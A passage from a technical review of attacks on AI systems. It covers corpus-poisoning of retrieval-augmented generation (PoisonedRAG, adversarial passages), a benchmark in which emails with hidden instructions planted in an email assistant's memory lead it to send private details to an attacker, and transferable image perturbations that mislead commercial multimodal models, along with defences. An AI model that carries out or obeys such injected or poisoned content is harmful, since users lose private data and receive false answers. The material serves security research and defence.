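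Suppose k is 2 and the embedding of a question about one of the animals is (0.6, 0.8). A genuine record stating that the animal is a dog has the embedding (0.5, 0.7), so it scores 0.86. A record about its meals, at (0.8, 0.2), scores 0.64. An attacker plants a record stating that the animal is a cat, with the embedding (0.4, 0.6), and it scores 0.72. The false record replaces the one about meals in the top two, so the model now receives one record stating that the animal is a dog and one stating that it is a cat.

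Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out the two conditions that a planted document P must meet. If D is the clean store, Γ the set of planted documents and R the attacker's chosen answer, they are:

retrieval condition: P is in top-k(q; D ∪ Γ)

generation condition: answer(q, top-k(q; D ∪ Γ)) = R

The chance of success is roughly the product of two probabilities:

Pr(P is retrieved) × Pr(the answer is R, given that P is retrieved)

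If the retriever selects the false record 80% of the time, and the model answers "cat" in 60% of those cases, the attack succeeds 48% of the time. An attacker could raise the selection rate to 100% by filling the record with words from the question, but if this garbles the record so badly that the model answers "cat" only 10% of the time, the success rate falls to 10%.

### Passages that rank high for many questions

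The first condition is the easier one to study on its own. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, looked for passages that a retriever would select for almost any question. They wanted the passage a with the highest average similarity to a set of training questions:

choose a to maximise the average of E(q) · E′(a)

They started with an ordinary passage of 50 tokens and replaced one token at a time, using the same linear estimate that Wallace and colleagues had used to find triggers for text classifiers. To make several passages, they grouped training questions with similar embeddings and computed one passage for each group.

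The table shows how often at least one planted passage appeared among the top 20 results. The store held 2.6 million Wikipedia passages. None of the test questions were used to compute the planted passages. The five retrievers are public models.

| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| Contriever-ms | 0.5% | 52.5% | 80.9% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 14.7% | 34.3% |
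| DPR-mul | 0.0% | 10.6% | 28.3% |
| DPR-nq | 0.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

Contriever, which was trained on unlabelled text, was far more vulnerable than the other retrievers, which were also trained on pairs of questions and correct passages. With 500 planted passages, less than 0.02% of the store, every retriever selected at least one of them for half or more of the questions.

The passages also worked on new subjects. Zhong and colleagues used general-knowledge questions to compute 50 passages for Contriever, then added them to eight other collections. Contriever selected at least one of them for 94.1% of questions about finance, and for 69.6% of questions in the collection where the attack did worst. They ran this test only on Contriever, the most vulnerable retriever they studied, so the others may be harder to fool this way. The attacker also needs a large sample of questions. *Reproducing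 HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) notes that Zhong and colleagues assumed access to a complete training set.

These passages are mostly nonsense, so they can spoil search results without making a model give a chosen answer. When the researchers put a false claim at the start of each passage and optimised only the rest, Contriever retrieved at least one of ten passages for 59.6% of questions. A user would then see the claim, but the experiment did not test whether an answering model would repeat it.

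### PoisonedRAG

Zou and colleagues targeted one question at a time and tried to meet both conditions. Each planted text has two parts. The first part gets the text retrieved. An attacker who has the retriever's weights can optimise this part, while an attacker without them uses the question itself, since few texts would be more similar to it. The second part is a passage of about 30 words, written by a language model, that supports the false answer. The attacker checks that a model gives this answer when given only this passage as context.

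The researchers planted five texts per question in a store of 2,681,468 texts, and the system retrieved five texts for each question. The table compares the version of the attack that needs no access to the retriever with simpler attacks. Google's PaLM 2 answered the questions. The middle column shows the average share of the five retrieved texts that the attacker had planted.

| What the attacker plants | Retrieved texts that are planted | Attacker's answer given |
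|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 100% | 3% |
| Nonsense passages, as in Zhong and colleagues | 99% | 1% |
| Only the false passage | 48% | 69% |
| The question and the false passage | 96% | 97% |

The first two attacks meet the retrieval condition but almost always fail the other. The false passage alone succeeds more often than one might expect from its 48%, because one planted text among the five is sometimes enough. On HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require facts from more than one article, false passages worked every time, even without the question placed in front of them.

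Access to the retriever's weights made little difference. With PaLM 2, the optimised version also succeeded on 97% of these questions and did slightly worse than the simple version on the other two collections. Optimising for similarity can damage the meaning of a text, which may cancel out the gain in retrieval.

Some features of the test favoured the attacker. The system answered only 70% of these questions correctly before the attack, so in many cases there may have been no good answer to displace. The attacker also knew the exact wording of each question. Rewording the questions lowered the attack's success rate from 97% to 87%. The researchers also counted any answer that contained the attacker's chosen words as a success. When they read the answers, the rate for GPT-4 fell from 97% to 92%, though for PaLM 2 it rose by one percentage point.

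The attack had almost no effect on questions the attacker had not chosen. Out of 1,000 such questions, the retriever selected a planted text for 0.3%, and none of the answers changed. An operator who checks the system's average accuracy would therefore not notice the attack, as with targeted poisoning of training data.

### Stricter conditions

When all five retrieved texts are planted, the model's answer can draw on no other retrieved text. Zou and colleagues found that the attack succeeded less often once the system retrieved more texts than the attacker had planted. When the system retrieved 50 texts, about five of them planted, the attack still worked on 41% of the HotpotQA questions.

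*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. The 41% result doesn't necessarily contradict this, because most of the 45 clean texts may have been about something else. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) tested the idea by adding more relevant, correct texts to the stores of existing datasets. Every attack it tested became less successful as the store grew. The most resilient attack, CRAG-AK, was designed to make each planted text as effective as possible. On the original datasets, simple attacks often did about as well as complicated ones.

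In their defence paper *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) placed a single poisoned passage among ten search results. Two small public models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, gave the attacker's answer to 37% and 38% of questions, whereas Zou and colleagues had reported 97% on questions from the same collection. For questions about recent news, the rates were 80% and 76%. The models could answer very few of the news questions without documents, so they probably had less knowledge of their own to contradict the false passage.

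Real systems also split long documents into chunks before they compute embeddings. *Confundo* (2026) criticises earlier evaluations for using documents so short that this step made no difference. Splitting a long document could put the sentence that gets it retrieved in one chunk and the false claim in another, so neither chunk would meet both conditions.

*Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded more often when the same false text appeared in several of the databases a system searched, and that adding clean databases partly offset this effect. Systems with stronger retrievers gave more correct answers and selected fewer harmful texts. An attacker who controls one page is therefore less likely to succeed than the 97% figure suggests, particularly on a subject that many reliable pages cover.

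### Stores that decide a label

Some classifiers label a new picture directly from a store, by finding the k labelled examples whose embeddings are most similar to the picture's and returning their most common label. To meet the generation condition, an attacker must make the chosen label the most common of the k. If k is 5 and there are only two labels, an attacker who wants a dog labelled "cat" needs three planted examples among the five. Slightly altered copies of the dog's photograph, labelled "cat", would be very close to it, for the same reason that a copy of the question works in PoisonedRAG. Anyone who checked the labels would catch these copies, so a more careful attacker would need pictures of cats with embeddings close to the dog's, as in the clean-label attacks on training data.

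Other systems give the retrieved material to a language model and ask it to choose a label. Zou and colleagues tested this with FEVER, a dataset for labelling claims as supported by the retrieved texts, refuted by them or lacking enough information. They chose a wrong label for each of 100 claims and planted five texts per claim. The model gave the attacker's label to 97% of the claims when the attacker had no access to the retriever, and to 88% when the attacker did. At least 98% of the retrieved texts were planted in both cases, so the difference arose when the model chose the labels. This is direct evidence that planted documents can force a chosen classification, although the documents were written arguments and did not carry labels.

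*Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an attack on a language model that judges whether a film review is positive or negative after reading a few labelled reviews in its instructions. The attacker adds a harmless-looking trigger sentence to some of the negative examples and leaves their labels correct, so that the model will associate the sentence with the negative label. This clean-label backdoor requires no training. However, the attacker controls the instructions directly, so the poisoned examples don't have to compete for selection. An attacker who could only add examples to a large store would also have to meet the retrieval condition.

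### Transfer between retrievers and between answering models

An attack on a retrieval system can transfer in two ways. A different retriever may select the same text, and the text may lead a different answering model to give the attacker's chosen answer. The evidence for these two kinds of transfer is quite different.

Passages optimised for one retriever hardly ever work on another. Zhong and colleagues tested theirs on other retrievers and found success rates below 0.5% between similar models and zero between different families. Even Contriever-ms, which is Contriever after further training on questions, almost never retrieved passages optimised for the original. The passages also failed completely against BM25, an older method that ranks documents by the words they share with the question.

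Planted text that is relevant to the question transfers easily between retrievers, because every good retriever has to find relevant text. The simple version of PoisonedRAG, which used no retriever to prepare its texts, succeeded on 95% to 97% of general-knowledge questions across three retrievers, and on 83% to 91% of questions from a web search engine.

The attack also transferred well between answering models. False passages written by GPT-4 were tested on eight models from four families, and success on the general-knowledge questions ranged from 88% for Vicuna-7B to 97% for GPT-4, PaLM 2 and LLaMA-2-7B. Passages written by LLaMA-2-7B, a much smaller model than GPT-4, still succeeded 92% of the time against PaLM 2. However, these were 2023 models, and they were instructed to answer from the documents they received.

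*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an attacker can make newer models take a harmful action, rather than produce a wrong label. The target is an email assistant that keeps a memory of past sessions. The attacker sends an email with hidden instructions, which the assistant reads and stores. After 100 unrelated sessions, the user mentions something private, such as a salary or an illness. The attack succeeds if the assistant then sends the private details to the attacker.

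An automated search refined the emails against GPT-5-mini. The researchers then used them unchanged on GPT-5, a larger model from the same company.

| Memory system | What it keeps | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval memory | Excerpts of past sessions, selected by similarity | 80% | 70% |
| Mem0 | Short facts that a language model extracts and merges | 85% | 0% |
| Sliding window | The most recent text, in full | 60% | 35% |
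| Explicit list | Notes that the assistant decides to save | 15% | 5% |

The two most successful attacks on GPT-5-mini had almost the same success rate, but one worked nearly as well on GPT-5 and the other did not transfer at all. Das and colleagues suggest that Mem0 and the explicit list require more precisely formatted text, which the attacker would have to refine against the new model. Retrieval memory stores excerpts unchanged, so GPT-5 probably read much the same words as GPT-5-mini. Test results for one memory system are therefore a poor guide to another, even when the models are the same.

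The researchers expect that emails refined against GPT-5 itself would do better, so the zero result doesn't prove that Mem0 protects GPT-5. The paper says each figure comes from 60 runs, but every attack rate in its tables is a multiple of 5%, which fits 20 independent results better. Small differences between the rates may be due to chance.

Storing only the user's own messages in the retrieval memory cut the attack's success rate against GPT-5-mini from 80% to zero, because the attacker's email was never stored. But the assistant could no longer recall any of its own earlier suggestions.

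### One answer per document, then a vote

A system can limit the influence of a planted document by processing it separately from the others. Xiang and colleagues have the model answer the question once for each retrieved document, then combine the answers. This resembles the vote between networks trained on separate parts of the data, but the operator separates the documents when a question arrives, and no training is needed.

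For multiple-choice questions, the system returns the most common answer. Suppose it retrieves k documents and the attacker can plant m of them. The planted documents push out at most the m lowest-ranked clean ones, so the operator looks at the votes of the other k − m. If the winner has n₁ of these votes and the runner-up n₂, no attack can change the answer as long as:

n₁ − n₂ > m

If one of ten documents is planted, the attacker controls only one vote. Suppose the other nine produce five votes for "dog" and three for "cat", with one document yielding no useful answer. The attacker can raise "cat" to four votes at most, so "dog" still wins. The guarantee holds whatever the planted document contains and however much the attacker knows about the system.

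Free-text answers are harder to count, because "a dog" and "it's a young terrier" may mean the same thing. One version of the defence extracts the keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and asks the model to answer again from those keywords alone. If n documents produced an answer, the default minimum is the smaller of 0.2n and 3. When all ten documents produce an answer, a keyword must appear in two answers, so a single planted document can't introduce a new word. Questions that few documents can answer are hard to protect, because when only five produce an answer, one appearance is enough and the attacker's word gets through.

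Another version works one token at a time. For each possible next token, it adds up the probabilities the model gives after reading each document separately. Each document can add at most 1 to a token's total, which limits what the attacker can do.

The researchers tested 100 questions from each of three question sets, using ten documents from Google Search and allowing for one planted document. For multiple-choice questions, they could guarantee a correct answer to 71% with Mistral-7B and 69% with Llama-2-7B, compared with accuracies of 81% and 78% without an attack. For short free-text answers, the guarantees covered only 26% to 38% of questions. The defence did better in practice than these guarantees. One poisoned passage succeeded 3% to 15% of the time with the defence, compared with 37% to 80% without it.

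Answering took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as usual. The slowdown is less than tenfold because each of the ten calls to the model includes only one document. Without an attack, accuracy hardly changed in most of the question tests, although one combination lost 7 percentage points. The method suits questions that a single document can answer. When an answer requires combining facts from two documents, no single call contains both.

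The guarantee weakens as the attacker plants more documents, and it disappears when five of the ten are planted. PoisonedRAG plants five texts per question and gets nearly all of them retrieved, so this defence depends on the retriever, or a limit on who can write to the store, to keep most of them out. Xiang and colleagues consider a small number of planted documents realistic for web search, where an attacker would have to push several pages into the top results.

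Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, point out that the attack success rate can hide errors a defence causes. Suppose an attack works on 40 of 100 questions without a defence and 25 with it. The defence may have prevented 15 attacks, or it may have prevented 20 and made the system give the attacker's answer to five questions it had previously got right. They ran the same questions with and without the poison, and with and without the defence, and found that existing defences do introduce such answers. They also separated answers that only mention the attacker's claim from answers that endorse it, and found that which defence looked best depended on the measure.

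### Live search and the Pravda network

In most of these experiments, the researchers placed the false text in their own copy of a document store or directly among the search results. An attacker on the open web must first get a page indexed and ranked. Xiang and colleagues cite a case in which Google's AI-written search summaries suggested putting glue on pizza because of unreliable content on a web page. This case shows that one bad page can alter an answer, but not that an attacker can choose the question and the answer in advance.

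The best-known large-scale attempt to influence chatbots involves the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network in about a third of its tests. Seven of the chatbots linked to the network's articles. Some of the test questions assumed the false claim was true, which probably raised the rate.

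Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, found much less. In their small test of four chatbots, 8% of answers referred to the network's sites and 5% repeated disinformation. Most of the answers that cited the sites described them as unverified or disputed, so the cited pages had often met the retrieval condition but failed the other. The researchers think the sites turn up mainly where few reliable sources cover a subject, which would fit the benchmark in which attacks weakened as the store gained more correct texts.

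Neither study can show how many answers the network changed. A chatbot may have found a false claim on another site or learned it during pretraining, in which case it would have given the same answer without the network's pages. Measuring the effect would require asking the same questions with those pages removed from the search results, which outsiders usually can't do with a commercial chatbot.

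## From 2023: perturbed images against commercial multimodal models

Commercial assistants such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini accept pictures from users, so an attacker can alter the photograph of the dog instead of planting a false record about it. These companies keep their models' weights secret, so the attacker has to design the alteration on other models and rely on it transferring.

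### Matching a target picture

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* why the encoder is the natural place to attack a multimodal large language model (MLLM). In most MLLMs, an encoder turns the picture into embeddings, which a language model processes along with the user's text. Many developers start from a pre-trained encoder such as CLIP, and anyone can download several versions of CLIP.

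The attacker takes the dog photograph, x, and a photograph of a cat, c, and alters x until several open encoders give it nearly the same embedding as c. If φⱼ is the jth of J encoders, the attacker's problem is:

minimise W₁L₁ + … + W_J L_J, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

where Lⱼ = 1 − cos(φⱼ(x + δ), φⱼ(c))

The weights W set how much each encoder counts. The attacker then sends the altered photograph to the commercial model, hoping the model will describe a cat. This resembles the feature collisions in *Poison Frogs!*, except that the attacker alters a picture given to the finished model instead of a training example. It also avoids the problem of missing labels, because any picture can serve as the target.

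In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) trace the approach to AttackVLM, a 2023 attack that worked on open multimodal models. When they tried AttackVLM on six commercial models, it succeeded on at most 1% of pictures.

### Crops, patches and frequencies

Later attacks kept the same goal but compared the two pictures differently. M-Attack, from *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), crops a random part of the altered picture at each step, resizes it, and moves its embedding towards the target's. Many of the crops would miss a cat pattern confined to one corner, so the attack has to spread the target's features across the picture.

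A single embedding can't record every detail of a picture, but CLIP-style encoders also divide the picture into patches and produce an embedding for each one. CLIP ViT-B/16, for example, produces 196 patch embeddings for a 224-by-224-pixel picture. FOA-Attack, from *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025), uses both kinds of embedding. It clusters similar patches and matches the altered picture's clusters with the target's using optimal transport.

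Suppose each picture has two clusters. The altered picture's first cluster is at a distance of 0.2 from the cat's face and 0.8 from its tail, and its second is 0.3 from the face and 0.4 from the tail. If each cluster were matched to whatever was closest, both would be matched to the face, and nothing would push the picture towards having a tail. Optimal transport has to use every cluster equally, so it matches the first cluster to the face and the second to the tail, which gives the smallest average distance, 0.3. Because this rule forces a match even for a cluster that has no good one, Jia and colleagues relax it for poorly matched clusters. They also vary the picture's brightness and colour balance during the calculation, so that the perturbation depends less on how one encoder responds to them.

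Yuan and colleagues argue that clusters of patches mostly repeat what the overall embedding already contains, because neighbouring patches are so alike. Their own method, FRA-Attack, separates what the patches have in common from how they differ. If e₀ to e_{P−1} are the embeddings of the P patches, it computes:

F_k = Σₙ eₙ cos(π(n + ½)k / P)

When k is 0, every cosine is 1, so F₀ is the sum of all the patch embeddings. For any higher k, the cosines add up to zero, so whatever the patches share cancels out. If four patches had the values 5, 5, 5 and 9, the components above F₀ would be the same as for 0, 0, 0 and 4. FRA-Attack takes the ten strongest components from k = 10 upwards and matches them with the target's by optimal transport, while still matching the overall embeddings.

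The attack also filters the gradient with respect to the pixels. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the part of the gradient specific to one surrogate lies mostly in its fine detail. They split the gradient into patterns from coarse (d = 0) to fine (d = 1) and multiply each by (1 − d)^1.5, which keeps 35% of a pattern at d = 0.5 and 12.5% of one at d = 0.75. The attack then takes a step with momentum, like many earlier attacks on classifiers.

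Both additions raised success on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but on Gemini 3 Flash the attack did slightly better without the gradient filter (53.1% compared with 50.8%). Changing the lower limit on k from 10 to 5, 15 or 20 made almost no difference, so the results don't show that the useful information lies in one particular band.

### Results on commercial models

Yuan and colleagues paired 1,000 photographs with 1,000 unrelated target pictures and computed the perturbations on three CLIP encoders, with a budget of 16/255. Each victim model then described the altered photograph and the target picture. GPT-4o scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and an attack counted as successful if the score was above 0.5.

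| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 23.4% | 49.2% | 26.8% |
| FOA-Attack | 27.3% | 51.3% | 30.9% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 37.9% | 64.5% | 47.5% |
| FRA-Attack | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| FRA-Attack, with the victim's reasoning mode on | 46.1% | 74.0% | 51.0% |

M-Attack-V2, a later version of M-Attack, also searches for pictures similar to the target by default. The researchers switched this off to give every attack a single target picture, so the table may understate M-Attack-V2's performance.

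Letting the models reason before they answered hardly changed the results. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the error arises when the encoder processes the picture, so the models reason from the wrong evidence.

The researchers used the same 1,000 pairs for every model, so the success rates give some idea of how often one image fools several models. The rates for Claude and Gemini add up to 127.6%, so if both received the same altered files, at least 27.6% of the files fooled both. The share that fooled all three models could be anywhere from zero to 44.5%.

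The attack's success depends heavily on the perturbation budget. In a smaller test with 100 pairs, the average success rate over the three models was 4% at 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255, 60% at 16/255 and 80% at 32/255. The attack almost always fails at 4/255, the budget Fenaux and colleagues used for ImageNet classifiers.

Slightly blurring each altered picture before the model saw it also weakened the attack. FRA-Attack's success rate was then 3% on GPT-5.4, 29% on Claude and 22% on Gemini, compared with 43%, 82% and 55% on 100 unblurred pairs. Saving the picture as a compressed JPEG file or cropping its edges did not weaken the attack. However, the attacker hadn't prepared for the blur, and could have accounted for it when calculating the alterations, as earlier attacks did with random resizing. The paper doesn't report how the blur affects the models' descriptions of ordinary pictures.

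### Why M-Attack's success rate fell

The title of the 2025 M-Attack paper claims a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, far above M-Attack's rates in the table. The newer target models explain part of the difference. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested M-Attack on old and new models under the same conditions, also with 1,000 pairs and a threshold of 0.5. It succeeded on 68.1% of pictures with GPT-4o and 23.0% with GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.4 rate is almost the same as the 23.4% that Yuan and colleagues measured.

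Even the 68.1% on GPT-4o is well below 90%, so differences in the test or updates to the model must also have affected the result. Success rates can vary widely even within one paper. In one test from *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, on five commercial models with a threshold of 0.3, M-Attack's success rate ranged from 17.9% to 89.1% and FOA-Attack's from 28.4% to 95.6%.

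### How similar the descriptions have to be

The threshold is one of the most important choices in these tests. Yuan and colleagues also give FRA-Attack's results for three others:

| Similarity score required | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.3 | 75.4% | 94.2% | 84.4% |
| Above 0.5 | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| Above 0.7 | 26.8% | 58.5% | 32.5% |
| Above 0.9 | 3.8% | 12.1% | 4.0% |

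Under the judge's instructions, two descriptions score 0.3 to 0.5 if they are related but not very similar, 0.5 to 0.7 if they have the same subject but differ in perspective or leave out details, and 1 if they have nearly the same meaning. A threshold of 0.3 can therefore count "a puppy on a sofa" as a success when the target is a cat on a sofa, while a threshold of 0.9 can reject a description that correctly names the cat but leaves out the sofa.

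The judge could also find similarities unrelated to the attack. The researchers don't report its scores for unaltered pictures, but the results for four older attacks that hardly work are a rough substitute. On the three models in the table, these attacks never succeeded at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.3, the loosest threshold, they were counted as successful on up to 9% of pictures, which suggests that a few of the successes at that threshold are false alarms.

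False alarms seem to be much more common for Gemma 3, an open model from Google. FRA-Attack succeeded on only 28.0% of pictures on it, the lowest rate among the 15 models tested. But the four older attacks scored 9% to 16% on Gemma 3, compared with at most 2% on any other model. At a threshold of 0.3, they scored 54% to 68% on Gemma 3. Perhaps Gemma 3 describes different pictures in similar terms, though the paper gives no explanation. If so, it is even more resistant than the 28% suggests. It isn't clear what makes it resistant.

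### From a description to an exact label

Jia and colleagues argue that multimodal models are harder to attack than classifiers because their answers are open-ended, so the attacker has no fixed label to aim for. But many answers also count as successes in an open-ended test. Yuan and colleagues asked only for descriptions, and they leave to future work whether the attack succeeds when users ask specific questions about a picture.

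The researchers came closest to testing for an exact label with a keyword test. GPT-4o chose up to three nouns from the description of each target picture, and the researchers checked whether these nouns or their synonyms appeared in the description of the altered picture. They seem to have used about 100 pairs of pictures.

| Keywords that appear | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
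| At least one | 73% | 92% | 83% |
| More than half | 52% | 76% | 64% |
| All | 20% | 28% | 21% |

If every target had three keywords, the average of the three rows is the chance that a given keyword appears, which is 48% for GPT-5.4, 65% for Claude and 56% for Gemini. An attacker who wants one particular word in the description might therefore get it about half the time or somewhat more, far above the rates at a threshold of 0.9.

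A model that mentions a cat in a description would not necessarily choose the label "cat", because a description can include both the dog and the cat, while a classifier has to pick one. If "dog" and "cat" are the only options, the added cat features must outweigh the remaining dog features. If the list contains a thousand classes, including several kinds of cat, a general resemblance to a cat may not be enough. However, the researchers chose their target pictures at random, and an attacker who only cares about the label could try many cat pictures and use the one that works best.

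These attacks change only how a model describes an image. Image attacks that try to bypass a model's safety training have generally transferred less well between models.

### Other tests in 2026

Wang, Ma and colleagues proposed their own attack, PRAF-Attack. It starts with a very coarse version of the target picture and adds detail in stages. It also matches the outputs of the encoders' intermediate layers, choosing layers whose gradients point in a similar direction to the overall loss gradient. PRAF-Attack uses five surrogates: the same three kinds of CLIP encoder, a small multimodal model called InternVL3-1B, and DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures without captions.

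| Attack | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 3.1 | Claude 4.6 | Claude 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 68.1% | 23.0% | 44.2% | 27.9% | 44.2% | 52.7% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 83.9% | 36.9% | 63.0% | 43.8% | 64.5% | 70.2% |
| PRAF-Attack | 92.5% | 60.8% | 81.3% | 70.2% | 69.2% | 76.5% |

The newer GPT and Gemini models were harder to fool than the older ones, but Claude 4.7 was easier to fool than Claude 4.6. A company can't assume that an update will make its model more resistant to these attacks.

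*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents VISTA, an attack that concentrates its perturbation on the regions of a picture that most influence a multimodal model's description. To find these regions, VISTA covers small parts of the picture with grey squares and checks how the description changes. One version queries an open model, Qwen3-VL, and the other queries the model under attack 121 times per picture.

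The researchers tested 100 pairs with a threshold of 0.3. The version that never queried the victim succeeded on 93% of pictures with GPT-5, 81% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Querying the victim added only four to six percentage points, so an attacker loses little by using the open model. Raising the threshold to 0.7 again made a large difference, as the success rates of the version with queries fell from 97% to 45% on GPT-5 and from 70% to 11% on Claude.

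Three people also judged 300 of the answers. The majority agreed with the automatic judge 93.7% of the time, which supports 0.3 as a test of whether the model describes roughly the right thing, but doesn't show that the model would choose the right label. The choice of measure can also change which attack looks better. On GPT-5, VISTA with queries and M-Attack had almost the same success rate (97% and 96%), but M-Attack's descriptions contained at least two of the three target keywords 63% of the time, compared with 39% for VISTA.

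The paper reports that M-Attack succeeded on only 9% of pictures with Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 64% for VISTA. But Yuan and colleagues measured 77.0% for M-Attack on the same model, with the same threshold and budget. Chance can't explain this gap, as the 95% confidence interval for the 9% figure is 4.8% to 16.2%. Wang, Ma and colleagues measured 44.2% on Claude 4.6 even with the stricter threshold of 0.5, so the 9% looks like the outlier. VISTA's advantage on Claude is uncertain until somebody explains the discrepancy.

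### Shared encoders or similar training data

These attacks might work on commercial models because the products contain one of the open encoders, or because separately trained encoders learn similar features. The companies don't say which encoders they use, so the evidence for either explanation is indirect.

Yuan and colleagues repeated their attack with ViT-B/16 as the only surrogate. The success rate was 6% on GPT-5.4, 23% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 14% on Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 43%, 82% and 55% for the three encoders together on 100 pairs. They don't give the number of pairs for the ViT-B/16 test, but it was probably also 100, since every rate is a whole number and they used 100 pairs in most of their other side experiments. With so few pairs, the true rate for GPT-5.4 could be from about 3% to 12%.

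If GPT-5.4 used an unmodified copy of ViT-B/16, a perturbation computed on that encoder should have worked much more often. One of the other two encoders could still explain the attack's success, but results on open models make this explanation less necessary. The six open models in the study use encoders from the CLIP, AIMv2 and SigLIP families, and FRA-Attack succeeded on 57.3% to 87.1% of pictures with each model except Gemma 3. The attack can therefore work without a shared encoder, although sharing one would probably make it more reliable.

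Similar training data is a plausible alternative. Developers train many of these encoders on captioned pictures from the web, so the encoders may share the kind of fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described. The encoders also have similar designs, since they all divide a picture into patches and process them with a transformer. Yuan and colleagues didn't vary the data separately from the design, so their results don't show which matters more.

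Surrogates trained in different ways might help an attacker find features that more models share. On GPT-5.4, PRAF-Attack with five varied surrogates did better than FRA-Attack with three CLIP encoders (60.8% compared with 44.5%). But when Wang, Ma and colleagues kept all five surrogates and stopped matching the intermediate layers, success on GPT-5.4 fell from 69% to 36% in a test with 100 pairs. Most of PRAF-Attack's advantage therefore seems to come from matching intermediate layers, and the variety of encoders may add little. A clearer test of the role of training data would use encoders of the same design trained on separate sets of pictures.
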